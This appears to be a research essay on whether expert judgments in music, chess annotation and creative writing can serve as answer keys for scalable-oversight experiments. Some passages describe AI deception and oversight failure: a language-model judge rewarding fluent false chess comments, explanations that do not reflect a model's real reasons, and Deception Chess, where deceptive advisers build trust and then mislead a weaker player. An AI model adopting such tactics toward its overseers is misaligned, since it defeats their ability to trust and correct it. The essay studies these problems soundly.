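Manturzewska's *The reliability of evaluation musical performance by music experts* analysed an unusually large set of 2,156 ratings from the 1960 Chopin competition, where 28 jurors each scored 77 pianists from 0 to 25 for playing one of Chopin's polonaises. The average correlation between jurors was 0.596. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all 28 jurors' scores has a reliability of about 0.98, so another jury of that size, drawn from the same kinds of people, should produce nearly the same ranking.

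Individual scores still varied widely. One juror's scores averaged 10 across the whole field, and another's averaged 21. A score of 15 put a pianist eighth on one juror's list and 65th on another's. One pianist, who finished near the bottom, received a 1 from one juror and a 16 from another. Manturzewska converted the scores to ranks to remove differences in severity, but this reduced the disagreement only slightly.

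One juror's outlying score shifts the average more on a small jury. In 1960 the pianist ranked first averaged 21.5 points and the one ranked fourth 19.4, a difference of about 0.7 points per place. A zero from one of 28 jurors would have lowered the leader's average by about 0.8 points, or roughly one place. On a jury of ten, it would have lowered the average by more than two points, or about three places. International juries now usually have between 7 and 13 members.

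Manturzewska also grouped the jurors by how closely their scores correlated. Some groups followed nationality. Scandinavian and American jurors, for example, formed separate groups. The two largest groups both included jurors from Poland, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. Manturzewska suggests that personality and schools of piano interpretation explain the rest, and says that the political situation in 1960 may have affected some jurors. A jury with a different mix of schools might therefore choose a different winner and be just as reliable.

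Like wine judges who taste in the same order, jurors may share errors. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium, the order of appearance is random, so it should not affect who wins. But a study of 21 violin and piano competitions there, which Parncutt (2018) reviews in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, found that musicians were less likely to win if they played near the start and more likely to win if they played near the end. Parncutt suggests that jurors may come to like a piece as they hear it again, remember recent performances more vividly, or begin with expectations that are too high.

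In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and Van Ours show why the winners' later careers are not a good test of whether the jury was right. Pianists with high scores in the Queen Elisabeth competition do better later, but this could be because they are better pianists or because the score itself brings them opportunities. To separate the two explanations, Ginsburgh and Van Ours used the random order of appearance, which affects a pianist's score but not the pianist's ability. They found that high scores had an effect of their own on later success, so a jury that chose badly would still appear to have predicted careers to some extent.

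Jurors may judge by what they see as well as what they hear. In Chia-Jung Tsay's "sight over sound" experiments, The Strad magazine reports, 1,164 volunteers tried to pick the winner from recordings of the three finalists in each of ten major violin and piano competitions. The recordings had sound only, video only, or both. Expert musicians who had only the sound identified the winner 25.7% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. According to The Violin Channel's *New Study Shows Classical Music Judged With Eyes, Not Ears*, nearly all participants, including highly trained musicians, did better with silent video than with sound alone.

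Experts may still be able to hear quality, because participants' answers were scored against the decision of a jury that had watched the musicians play. If gestures influenced the jurors, people who watched silent video had some of the information behind the decision that people who only heard the sound lacked. Parncutt describes an experiment that supports this explanation, in which jurors' ratings of one piano soundtrack changed when researchers combined it with footage of different pianists. The three finalists were also presumably close in quality, so anyone would find it hard to pick the winner by ear.

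A later experiment controlled the recordings more tightly. According to Neuroscience News' *Judging Music*, 301 adults, including brass band players, other musicians and people without musical training, compared Japanese high-school brass bands playing the same piece, filmed from consistent camera angles. The researchers used only bands that had won gold awards, to keep differences in skill small. This suits a study of visual influence but leaves little difference in quality for listeners to hear. An oversight experiment needs sound-only recordings of performers with a wide range of ability.

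### What untrained listeners can hear

The case for using music depends on laypeople being worse judges of it than musicians. *Layman versus Professional Musician* (Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues, 2015) tested this by recruiting 18 people with little or no musical training and comparing them with 18 experts of similar age from an earlier study. Both groups heard 166 untrained singers perform "Happy Birthday" and rated each one's accuracy from 1 to 9. Software had already measured how far each singer's intervals were from the correct size, how often the singer drifted into another key, and how often the tune went up instead of down, or down instead of up.

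The average rating from just three experts correlated at about 0.83 with the measured error in interval size and 0.81 with the number of key changes. For the laypeople, the correlations were about 0.79 and 0.71. These are absolute values, as larger errors went with lower ratings. A statistical model combining the three acoustic measures explained 81% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 66.5% in the laypeople's.

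The remaining difference suggests that the two groups listened for somewhat different things. Both penalized wrong intervals. Experts also marked singers down for leaving the key, but this had no clear effect on laypeople's ratings once the model controlled for interval errors. Laypeople disagreed with one another more than experts did, though less when they repeated the task 8 to 15 days later. The average rating of all 18 laypeople still followed the acoustic measures less closely than the experts' average did, so pooling did not fully close the gap.

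The task suited untrained listeners unusually well, because "Happy Birthday" is so familiar and the singers ranged from nearly perfect to wildly out of tune, with average interval errors from a tenth of a semitone to almost four semitones. The researchers say training might help more with operatic voices, atonal music or more complex structures. They also cite experiments in which musicians detect smaller pitch errors in melodies than other people can. An untrained listener may well miss a slightly flat note in an unfamiliar aria.

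Competitions that let the audience award its own prize provide evidence about interpretation. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023), in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, compared the audience's choice with the jury's in 370 editions of classical competitions between 1979 and 2021. The audience votes while the jury deliberates, so in principle neither knows the other's choice. The audience and jury chose the same winner 38% of the time. With an average of 5.4 finalists, random choices would match about 18% of the time, which makes κ roughly 0.24. The jury ranked about two thirds of audience favourites first or second but left 14% unranked.

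Every finalist in such a competition plays extremely well, so technique probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Asmat and colleagues believe that style and interpretation matter more, and that laypeople can hear differences in both. They also find that women were about four percentage points less likely than men to win the jury's first prize, and musicians from the host country about eight points less likely than foreigners. Neither group was at a clear disadvantage with audiences. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations cannot prove bias.

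Audience favourites were also 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely than other finalists to win a later competition, while the jury's first prize did not predict later wins. The audience result is only marginally significant, and the best first-prize winners may stop competing because they no longer need to. Asmat and colleagues point out that first-prize winners were about as likely as others to reach later finals, but that doesn't show whether the strongest of them kept competing.

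These audiences are also a poor substitute for laypeople, since many of their members would know too much to serve as non-experts in a sandwiching experiment. They include concert organizers, musicians' agents and devoted fans, and Asmat and colleagues call them "highly informed afficionados". The competitions do suggest that a jury's choice among excellent performers is a weak answer key, because informed listeners often prefer someone else and may have equally good reasons.

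### Music composed by AI

AI systems already make music that sounds finished to many listeners, so an experimenter could study composition with a model that really is more capable than its supervisor. But listeners may respond to the idea of an AI composer as well as to the music.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played instrumental excerpts to 178 people, of whom 54 were psychology students and the rest paid online participants. All 76 tracks came from two AI music generators, Suno and Stable Audio. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks, and they asked a third to guess whether each piece was by a human or an AI. Average liking on a five-point scale was 3.18 in the soundtrack group, 2.88 in the AI group and 2.87 in the group that guessed.

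When the researchers adjusted for personality, musical background and attitudes to AI, the advantage of the soundtrack label over the AI label shrank to 0.21 points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.43) and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes to AI largely explain the effect. The evidence for this is weak, because the adjusted difference is still about 70% of the original, and participants answered the questions about AI after hearing the music, so the label could have influenced their answers.

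Musical competence did not predict how much participants liked the tracks, but they rated their own competence, on statements such as being able to tell when an instrument is out of tune, and the study did not recruit professionals as a separate group. The generator affected ratings more than the label did, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's. In the group that guessed, listeners preferred the tracks they thought sounded human, with a correlation of 0.78 across tracks. They may have liked music because it seemed human, or assumed that music was human because they liked it.

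Direct comparisons of professionals and laypeople on the same AI pieces are scarce, and the clearest ones are several years old. Stammer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tubadji and colleagues in which people rated AI pieces lower after learning where they came from, and music experts were more critical of them than non-experts. In Moura and Maw (2021), professionals responded less emotionally than casual listeners. But when Ansani and colleagues (2024) described identical piano performances as human or AI, the preference for the supposedly human performances did not depend on musical expertise. These results concern how warmly people respond to AI music. An oversight experiment would also need to measure whether professionals agree on which AI piece is better, and whether laypeople choose differently.

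Untrained listeners can hear some crude faults in composition. In *When Good Harmony Is Not Enough*, Pavlíček, Pavlíčková and Štrausová (2026) gave 57 people, most with no musical training, six melodies with three accompaniments. One was a human reference, one came from a harmonizing program, and one came from the same program with a penalty for changing chords. The penalty cut chord changes by 70%, and in one excerpt the program repeated a single chord throughout. Without knowing which was which, listeners rated the human version and the ordinary program's version equally natural, at 3.52 out of 5, and the penalized version at 2.86. No experts took part, so we can't tell whether the human and machine harmonies were equally good or whether trained musicians would have heard a difference.

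Seven participants had said beforehand that they preferred calm harmony with few chord changes. They too thought the penalized version matched their preference less well than the other two versions. They had described their taste sincerely, but the description worked badly as a rule when a program applied it everywhere.

Checklists written by experts could fail in a similar way. Developers of language models increasingly ask specialists to break quality into small criteria, use another model to check each one, and combine the results into a reward for training. In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) consider applying this method to music, where a criterion might be whether a melody contains a note outside the expected scale. They object that it is unclear how to check such criteria reliably in audio, that expert panels are expensive, and that a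 system could satisfy the list without becoming more creative. They propose computed measures of value, novelty and surprise instead, but have not yet tested these against human judgments.

Experts also disagree about which criteria to score. Moura, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Solo music performance assessment criteria*, found 26 different assessment systems in 20 publications. Most separate technique from interpretation, but one study in their review found that better technique alone also raised the ratings for expression. Parncutt argues that scoring aspects separately makes juries more consistent but their scores less valid, because nobody can list in advance what an exceptional performer will do. The low agreement that Bortz and colleagues found suggests that a fixed list may not even make juries more consistent.

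*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) reports that automatic measures of music quality often match listeners' opinions poorly. Researchers now train models to predict human ratings instead. One dataset described in the survey has crowdsourced comparisons of 183,000 clips. If a developer used such a predictor as a reward model, nothing in the training would correct faults that musicians hear and the raters miss.

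### Which musical judgments could serve as an answer key

In music, consensus is the best supported of the four conditions for an expert label. Judges agree moderately, and if individual judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the average of nine judges' scores has a reliability of 0.9. This holds for recitals that differ clearly in quality, but expecting the same reliability among competition finalists would be unwise. Self-consistency still needs a proper test, in which judges hear some recordings again weeks later, when they are less likely to recognize them.

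Whether laypeople do markedly worse than experts depends on the question. They already judge a familiar tune so well that help could not improve their judgments much. Help may make more difference when they judge interpretation, but experts' verdicts on interpretation are also more likely to reflect a school or a fashion. As with wine, the answer key should include only comparisons on which two panels agree. For music, the panels could come from countries with different teaching traditions. Each judge should hear the recordings in a different random order, without video or names.

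Planted errors would give a firmer answer key, as planted faults would for wine. The experimenter could change one inner note of a chord in an unfamiliar piano piece, or lower a singer's note slightly, and ask listeners which of two recordings contains the error. An AI system could point to a particular second of the recording, and the listener could replay it as often as needed.

The verdict on AI compositions has to come from a panel. The experimenter should hide the composer's identity from everyone and ask each judge afterwards to guess it, because the listeners in Stammer and colleagues' experiment formed their own opinions about where the music came from. If the panel's ranking correlates with those guesses, it may reflect what the judges think of AI.

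## Chess annotation: checkable moves and explanations that need a judge

Chess players annotate a game by commenting on its moves. A full annotation has a mark for the move's quality ("!" for a good move, "??" for a serious blunder), a line of play that could follow, and a reason in words. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human. An engine estimates how far ahead one side is, usually in pawns, and predicts the line that would follow if both sides played well. It can therefore check an annotator's mark and line far more reliably than any panel can check a wine score, but it can't settle whether the reason captures the idea that matters or would help the reader.

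Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h6. (The letter is the column, counted from White's left, and the number is the row, counted from White's side.) White's rook takes the pawn on a7. Black's rook moves to d1, which is checkmate. An annotator would mark the capture "??" and give Black's reply, and any engine would confirm both.

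The annotator could then write that the capture leaves each side with three pawns, which is true but has nothing to do with why White lost. A comment that the capture allows mate on d1 is also true, but it only repeats the line. A beginner would learn more from a comment explaining that White's own pawns shut in the king, that the rook was the only piece guarding the first row, and that White should have moved one of those pawns before sending the rook away. That advice will apply in other games, though a master doesn't need it. A program could confirm the facts in all three comments, but choosing between them takes some knowledge of the reader.

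### Agreement about truth and about relevance

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, built a system that writes comments on chess moves, and had people rate the comments. The system tries to explain an engine's calculations through chess concepts, such as the safety of White's king. The researchers used an older engine, Stockfish 8, which scores each concept separately, to score 200,000 positions, and kept the top and bottom 5% for each concept. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine.

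This yields a direction in the network's activity for each concept. The system measures how far a move shifts the position along each direction and picks the concepts that change most. It gives these concepts and the engine's evaluation to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the comment.

Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776, well below master level, each rated 250 comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness. It scored 0.43 when given the engine's evaluation and 0.60 when also given the concepts, close to the 0.62 for comments people posted on a chess forum. The full system scored higher than the forum comments on relevance, 0.67 to 0.52.

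Agreement between the raters (κ) was 0.54 for correctness, 0.24 for both relevance and completeness, 0.23 for fluency and 0.18 for clarity. Correctness may have scored higher partly because the raters had three options for it and five for the other criteria. They may also have had different readers in mind when they judged relevance. All five raters were skilled players, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that commentary is often meant for beginners, whom they did not test.

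Even 0.54 is modest for a question that raters can usually settle by looking at the board, such as whether a bishop is under attack.

A comment can also give a reasonable verdict for a bad reason. In one of the study's examples, the comments from all three versions of GPT-4o are favorable to a queen move. The version without help adds that the move avoids exchanges, and the version with the engine's evaluation adds that it threatens to take a rook. The researchers mark both claims as wrong. Overall, the engine and the concepts together cut the rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces from 0.46 to 0.20, but the rate of mistakes about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28.

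*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measures truth and coverage separately. It splits each comment into small claims, which a language model checks using more than 15 chess tools, such as one that reports which squares a piece attacks. According to one comment, a queen move centralized the queen, attacked a bishop and prepared an invasion along an open column. The move did centralize the queen, but it did not attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the column.

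To measure coverage, they compare the claims that pass with an expert-reviewed list of ideas from human annotations of the same move. They also tell the models to write for club players, so that everyone has the same reader in mind.

Accuracy and coverage can change independently. When GPT-5.4 could use the chess tools while writing, its rate of false claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2%, but it still covered only about 44% of the experts' ideas. The tools helped it get facts right but not choose which ones to mention. Claude Opus 4.7's coverage did rise with the tools, from 45.3% to 58.3%, the highest in the study. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

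A comment that develops a sound plan gets no credit for it if the plan isn't on the list, so a coverage of 58% doesn't mean that the other 42% of the explanation was bad. Any answer key made from one set of annotations has this problem, since two good teachers may explain a move differently.

Even the models' verdicts on move quality need careful scoring. Hebbar and colleagues scored verdicts on 265 moves, 224 of which were sound, so a commentator who praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time. They therefore measured how well the models detected bad moves, which gives such a commentator a score of zero.

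### When a language model scores the explanation

Researchers want to avoid paying strong players to read thousands of comments. Kim and colleagues built an automatic judge, a language model that scores comments with the help of a chess engine's evaluation. Its scores correlated with human ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.40 for relevance to 0.56 for completeness, and Kim and colleagues suggested training commentary models to raise the judge's scores. Hebbar and colleagues later tested the judge on a fluent comment in which two of the three main claims were false, and it gave the comment 4.9 out of 5. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write confident but false comments, which would be a clear case of judge hacking.

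In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train LLAMIA, a system that feeds the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero directly into a language model. They compared it with a version that receives the engine's output only as text. GPT-4o supplied the training reward for commentary and also scored the finished comments, giving LLAMIA 0.75 and the text version 0.40. Those scores alone can't show whether LLAMIA explains chess better or has learned more about what GPT-4o scores highly.

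The researchers therefore also asked 12 players rated at least 1700 to compare the two systems' comments on 15 positions. The players preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 comparisons. On five-point scales, they rated LLAMIA's comments 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, against 3.2 and 2.5 for the other system's. Their preferences agreed with GPT-4o's at κ = 0.62, or 0.69 after adjusting for GPT-4o's tendency to score longer comments higher. This is fairly good evidence that LLAMIA's comments were better, though it comes from a small group of readers.

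The players also took a test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. After reading a comment, they estimated which side was ahead and by how much, and the researchers compared their estimates with the evaluation of the chess engine Stockfish. In simple positions, the correlation was about 0.8 with either system's comments. In complex positions, it was 0.69 with LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 with the text version's and 0.15 with no comment, so even these experienced players could hardly judge the complex positions unaided.

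This comes closer to measuring whether a comment helps, but a comment consisting only of "White is winning" would do well without explaining anything. The test also used only five complex positions. A stricter test would hide the verdict, or ask readers to evaluate a new position where the same idea applies.

A model can now play chess extremely well and explain its moves, so it matters more who judges the explanations. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that joins a Leela network to a small language model. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions its most promising moves led to and combined the analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers then trained it to produce that explanation directly. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to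 the 2730 of the median grandmaster on the website Lichess.

QUEEN's explanations contain a recommended move, an expected line and prose. Bhaskar and colleagues use playing strength to assess the moves and tactical puzzles to assess how well QUEEN can support them, so both tests have correct answers. A language model scored the prose for coherence and rated it close to that of GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger model. Coherence is a weak test, since the comment that scored 4.9 out of 5 was fluent too. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) goes further and has a language model judge usefulness. This critic sees the engine's full analysis of a puzzle and decides whether a description would let a competent player follow the right strategy without calculating. That is the right question, but the critic's answer is a prediction about human readers that someone still has to check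 with real ones.

An engine can test some reasons indirectly. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) treats an explanation as a claim about what becomes true after one move but not after the alternative. If a comment recommends a move because it restricts an enemy knight, the knight should remain restricted in continuations that the commentator hasn't seen. When the paper tested eight language models this way, their explanations often relied on surface observations that did not hold in the unseen continuations. In the example above, "three pawns each" would probably fail this test and "the king has no way out" would pass. But the test can't show which of several lasting features a particular player needs to hear about.

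A good reason for a move may not be the model's own reason for choosing it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) points out that most earlier commentary systems were given the move or a list of candidate moves when writing their explanations. Such a system can justify a move without having chosen it for that reason. This matters little to a student, but it could badly mislead a supervisor who wants to know how a model makes decisions.

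### Beauty in chess problems

Annotators sometimes mark a move "!!" for brilliance. An engine can confirm that a surprising sacrifice wins, but not that it is beautiful. If strong players agreed about beauty, chess would have an answer key for beauty as well as for whether a move wins.

In *The Digital Synaptic Neural Substrate*, Iqbal, Guid and colleagues (2015) asked three titled experts to rate the beauty of 90 chess problems from 0 to 5. White had to force checkmate in three moves in each problem. The experts were a Woman Grandmaster, a FIDE Master, and a specialist in solving and composing problems. No two experts' ratings were significantly correlated. With 90 problems, any correlation above about 0.21 would have been significant, so these experts agreed less than most pairs of wine judges at the California State Fair.

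The researchers also asked the experts which problems a human had probably composed. At least two experts chose the same problem in eight cases, and Iqbal and colleagues treat this as a sign of shared judgment. But the experts picked 15, 16 and 27 problems, and random choices of those sizes would overlap on about ten, so this agreement is no better than chance.

This is a weak test of whether experts share a sense of beauty. A computer composed every problem, and the researchers kept those that an aesthetics program scored highest, which narrowed the range of quality further. The experts found the problems poor or too easy, and the average rating for each of the three groups of problems was below 0.9 out of 5. Two of the raters were also co-authors, though they did not know the details until the experiment was over. A fairer study would mix prize-winning problems with mediocre ones.

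Large groups of ordinary players seem to share some preferences. Lichess users vote on whether they like a puzzle, and Harini and colleagues trained LLAMIA to predict the resulting scores. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.52, so the votes can't be pure noise. The systems that received the engine's output only as text reached at most 0.12. These results suggest that popular taste is partly related to the structure of a position, but they give little indication of whether masters would agree with the crowd.

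### Advisers who want the player to lose

In a real game, a player has to decide whether to act on an explanation. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using this decision to study advice from a more capable AI. A player would receive advice from a chess program much stronger than either player. The program might be set up to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. Those odds would be bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

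They suggested training such advisers with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and whose ideas researchers have since taught to grandmasters. The player would also be an AI at first, because training takes millions of games, but humans could replace it later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser had suggested, so that the researchers could see whether the advice had any effect. The researchers would look for the level of distrust at which the player stopped listening. They would also need to exclude hopeless positions, where even a suspicious player has nothing to lose by following advice.

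Miller and colleagues expected a deceptive adviser to need some understanding of people, because an obvious blunder would give it away. It would have to find moves that look good but fail several moves later. An honest adviser would have trouble being believed, because the best move may look strange and a deceiver can offer the same assurances. They also suggested letting an honest and a deceptive adviser debate in front of the player.

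In 2023 a group of volunteers tried something similar with human advisers and called it Deception Chess. A weaker player faced a computer opponent and discussed each move in an online chat with three stronger players. One of them wanted the player to win and the other two wanted a loss, but the player did not know which adviser was which.

In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The organizer, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the computer's rating at 1200 to 1300. On this kind of scale, someone rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%, counting a draw as half a win.

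The dishonest advisers began by suggesting good moves to gain trust. On move 17 one of them proposed a pawn advance, which became White's first big mistake. The honest adviser had considered two replies but missed the one that the computer played. On move 21 the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. The other dishonest adviser said the queen could get trapped there and the suggestion was probably a plot. The player believed this and chose d3 instead, which turned out to be the best move, so the dishonest adviser had accidentally corrected the honest adviser's mistake.

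Good advice could also look suspicious. On move 30, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but nobody trusted a sacrifice. The player chose another move and still won, helped by several computer blunders. One dishonest adviser kept recommending a pointless king move that everyone else thought was terrible. That adviser later explained that backing down would also have looked wrong, since an honest adviser wouldn't abandon a move just because possible liars disliked it.

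After the game, the player thought there was a 70% chance that the adviser who had argued against the queen move was the honest one. That adviser was dishonest, so the player had won without working out whom to trust. The organizer still found the win mildly encouraging, but wondered whether an honest adviser should sometimes recommend a less suspicious move than the best one.

The second game had a wider gap in skill. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The computer's official rating was 1400, which the organizer thought was inflated. The player, who had Black, was unsure of chess notation and at least once made a different move from the one the advisers suggested. On move 17, the honest adviser strongly recommended exchanging queens, but the player followed the dishonest advisers and moved a knight.

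On move 22, one of the dishonest advisers suggested using that knight to take a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and took the rook at once. White then captured Black's queen and gave checkmate 12 moves later. Afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, but had not realized that there were two liars. When told there was a second, the player correctly identified that adviser with 90% confidence, and so was better at identifying the liars than the player who won.

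### One move instead of a whole game

The organizer ran only these two games, too few to show how often honest advice wins. The organizer thought that the skill gap in the first game was too small, and that a deceptive AI would be unlikely to correct an honest adviser's mistakes by accident. In the second game, the player could not follow lines longer than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one struggled to show why one principle mattered more than another. One commenter concluded that debate will fail once the skill gap is large enough, because both sides can always appeal to general rules and the judge cannot tell which rule fits the case.

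The organizer considered the confusion over notation and the lack of time flaws in the second game. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advice will also be confused and hurried, and that a good adviser should anticipate this. Another replied that someone who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest. Playing some games with only honest advisers would show how much deception contributed to the loss.

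A full game also gives the player information that a supervisor of advanced AI may not have. If a suggestion leads to disaster five moves later, the player learns to distrust whoever made it. One commenter thought learning from hindsight would be very useful in practice, but that an experiment on judging arguments should exclude it. The same commenter pointed out that, with enough time, the advisers can play out each other's suggestions on a board until one suggestion fails. The player can then judge the result instead of the arguments.

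The commenter proposed using a single move instead, in a position where strong players agree on the best choice but weak players can't identify it. The player would hear the advisers, choose, and go to a new position without learning the outcome. The first game took about two and a half hours and gave one result. At three minutes per position, the same time would allow 50 decisions. If each decision were between two moves, someone guessing would have less than a 2% chance of getting 33 or more right. Experimenters have since run debates with much larger samples in other domains.

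An engine could supply the answers by itself, but it may prefer a move because of a long calculation that no adviser could put into words. A move that strong players choose independently probably has a reason that one person can explain to another, so their agreement would still be useful. The positions also need to be chosen carefully, because an honest adviser can simply show the player a two-move tactic, while a vague strategic advantage may leave the advisers exchanging general principles, as they did in the second game. The experimenter should also ask the player why the chosen move is better, because the player may pick the right move for a false reason.

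## Poems and short stories rated by experts, novices and language models

No program can check the quality of a poem the way an engine can check a chess move. Psychologists who study whether some change makes people write more creatively therefore usually ask a panel of judges. Their standard procedure is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges who know the field each rate a set of works for creativity. They work alone, compare the works only with each other, and receive no rubric, training or definition of "creative".

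In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) told judges to read a set of poems twice. On the first reading, each judge sorted the poems into low, medium and high groups. On the second, the judge scored each poem from 1 to 6, with roughly equal numbers of poems at each level. A 6 therefore means only that a poem is among the best in its set, and a mediocre poem can get a 6 if the others are weak.

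The case for the technique is that prize committees work in much the same way. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) argue that the best available measure of creativity is the combined opinion of a field's current experts, though they accept that later experts may disagree. This is Hume's standard, the joint verdict of good critics, without his test of time. It makes the experts right by definition, so their agreement can't show that they are following more than a fashion.

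### What a high alpha means

Researchers usually report the panel's agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the average rating is. Values above 0.7 are typical, and many panels reach 0.8 or 0.9. If the judges spread their scores about equally, alpha follows the Spearman-Brown formula, and one can work backwards from the alpha of k judges to the average correlation r between two of them:

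r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

In one study described below, 13 experts rated poems with an alpha of 0.88. The formula gives a correlation between two experts of 0.88 / (13 − 12 × 0.88) = 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, two experts with that correlation will agree about 62% of the time on which of two randomly chosen poems is more creative, compared with 50% by chance. That puts them near the bottom of the range for wine judges at the California State Fair.

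The average verdict of all 13 experts can still be a good answer key, but a single expert's verdict would be a poor substitute. Experts may also agree much better on some works than on others. In *Evaluating digital poetry* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2016), graduate students in experimental digital media agreed well on the best and worst digital poems they were given and disagreed about the rest.

### Ten experts and 106 students

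For the 2008 study, 205 college students each spent about ten minutes writing a haiku on a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. The 2009 study used short stories, which students also wrote in ten minutes, under the title "2305" or "Execution". Ten published writers and 106 students rated 203 of them. The correlations between two judges in this table come from the formula above, and the other figures are from the two studies:

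| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Alpha, all the students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Alpha, ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between two students | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between the experts' average and the students' average | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Individual students agreed little with each other, but the average rating from more than a hundred of them was very reliable. For the poems, this average was only weakly related to the poets' average. Noise can't explain the difference, because two averages with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.94 would correlate at about √(0.83 × 0.94) = 0.88 if both groups were judging the same thing. The students evidently shared a standard that differed from the poets'.

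Noise accounted for much more of the students' disagreement with the experts on the stories than on the poems. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random groups of ten from the same student raters. The correlation between a group's average ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, with a mean of 0.56. Using all 106 students raised it to about 0.7, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to about 0.74.

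An experimenter could improve lay judgments of these stories a good deal by asking more people, so any AI assistance should have to beat that simpler method. Asking more people would not have helped with the poems, because the students rated them by a consistent standard that the poets don't share. A reward model trained on the students' ratings would learn that standard.

I would be careful about generalizing from the poems, though.

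The poets may have been the wrong experts to rate haiku that students who were not writers wrote in ten minutes. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that creative writing teachers might be better judges of such work. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) describes a similar problem in a study of children's musical compositions. The three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another.

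The 2008 paper also reports that students scored the poems higher than the poets did, with averages of 4.47 and 3.09. But the students' average for one poem was 6.88, on a scale that supposedly ended at 6, so the two groups may have used different scales. That would not affect the correlation between their scores.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the students did so much better with stories than with poems because ordinary readers know fiction better than poetry. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the poems were also shorter than the stories. A haiku gives a reader very little to judge, though brevity alone wouldn't give the students a shared standard of their own.

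### Judges with some training

People with moderate training often give ratings close to those of experts. *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?* (Kaufman, Gentile and Baer, 2005) compared eight high-school students with 13 experts (teachers, writers and psychologists who study creativity). The students came from a summer arts programme that accepted a tenth of its creative writing applicants. Both groups rated the creativity of 28 poems and 27 stories by eighth graders, and their average ratings correlated at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories.

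On the poems, the students' alpha of 0.82 implies a correlation of 0.36 between any two students, the same as for the experts. The students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the four writers on the panel, slightly higher than the 0.73 between the writers and the teachers. With only 28 poems, that difference could easily be chance. The contrast with the 0.22 from the haiku study is also uncertain, because these poems were different and may have varied more in quality.

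The 2013 study avoids this problem by using the same stories as the 2009 study. Kaufman and colleagues had 41 partly trained people rate them: students doing creativity research, future primary-school teachers, future English teachers and working English teachers. Their averaged ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the 106 novices. Some of this advantage may come from motivation. The partly trained judges received a small fee, while the novices rated about 200 stories for course credit and may have given noisier ratings out of boredom, regardless of what they knew about fiction.

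Having some training doesn't always help this much. In a second experiment, first-year engineering students rated the creativity of mousetrap designs. Their average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of psychology students but only 0.52 with those of professional engineers. The experiment used just five mousetraps, so these figures are very uncertain.

Jonathan Plucker and colleagues found a similar gradient on a larger scale when they compared ratings of 680 films by professional critics, users of film websites and college students (129 students according to Kaufman and Baer, 169 according to The Psychologist). The critics' ratings correlated at 0.72 with the website users' and 0.43 with the students', while the users' and students' ratings correlated at 0.65. The website users thus fell between the other two groups, as one would expect if many of them were film enthusiasts. But the ratings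 were not blind, and people who rate films online may well have read the critics first.

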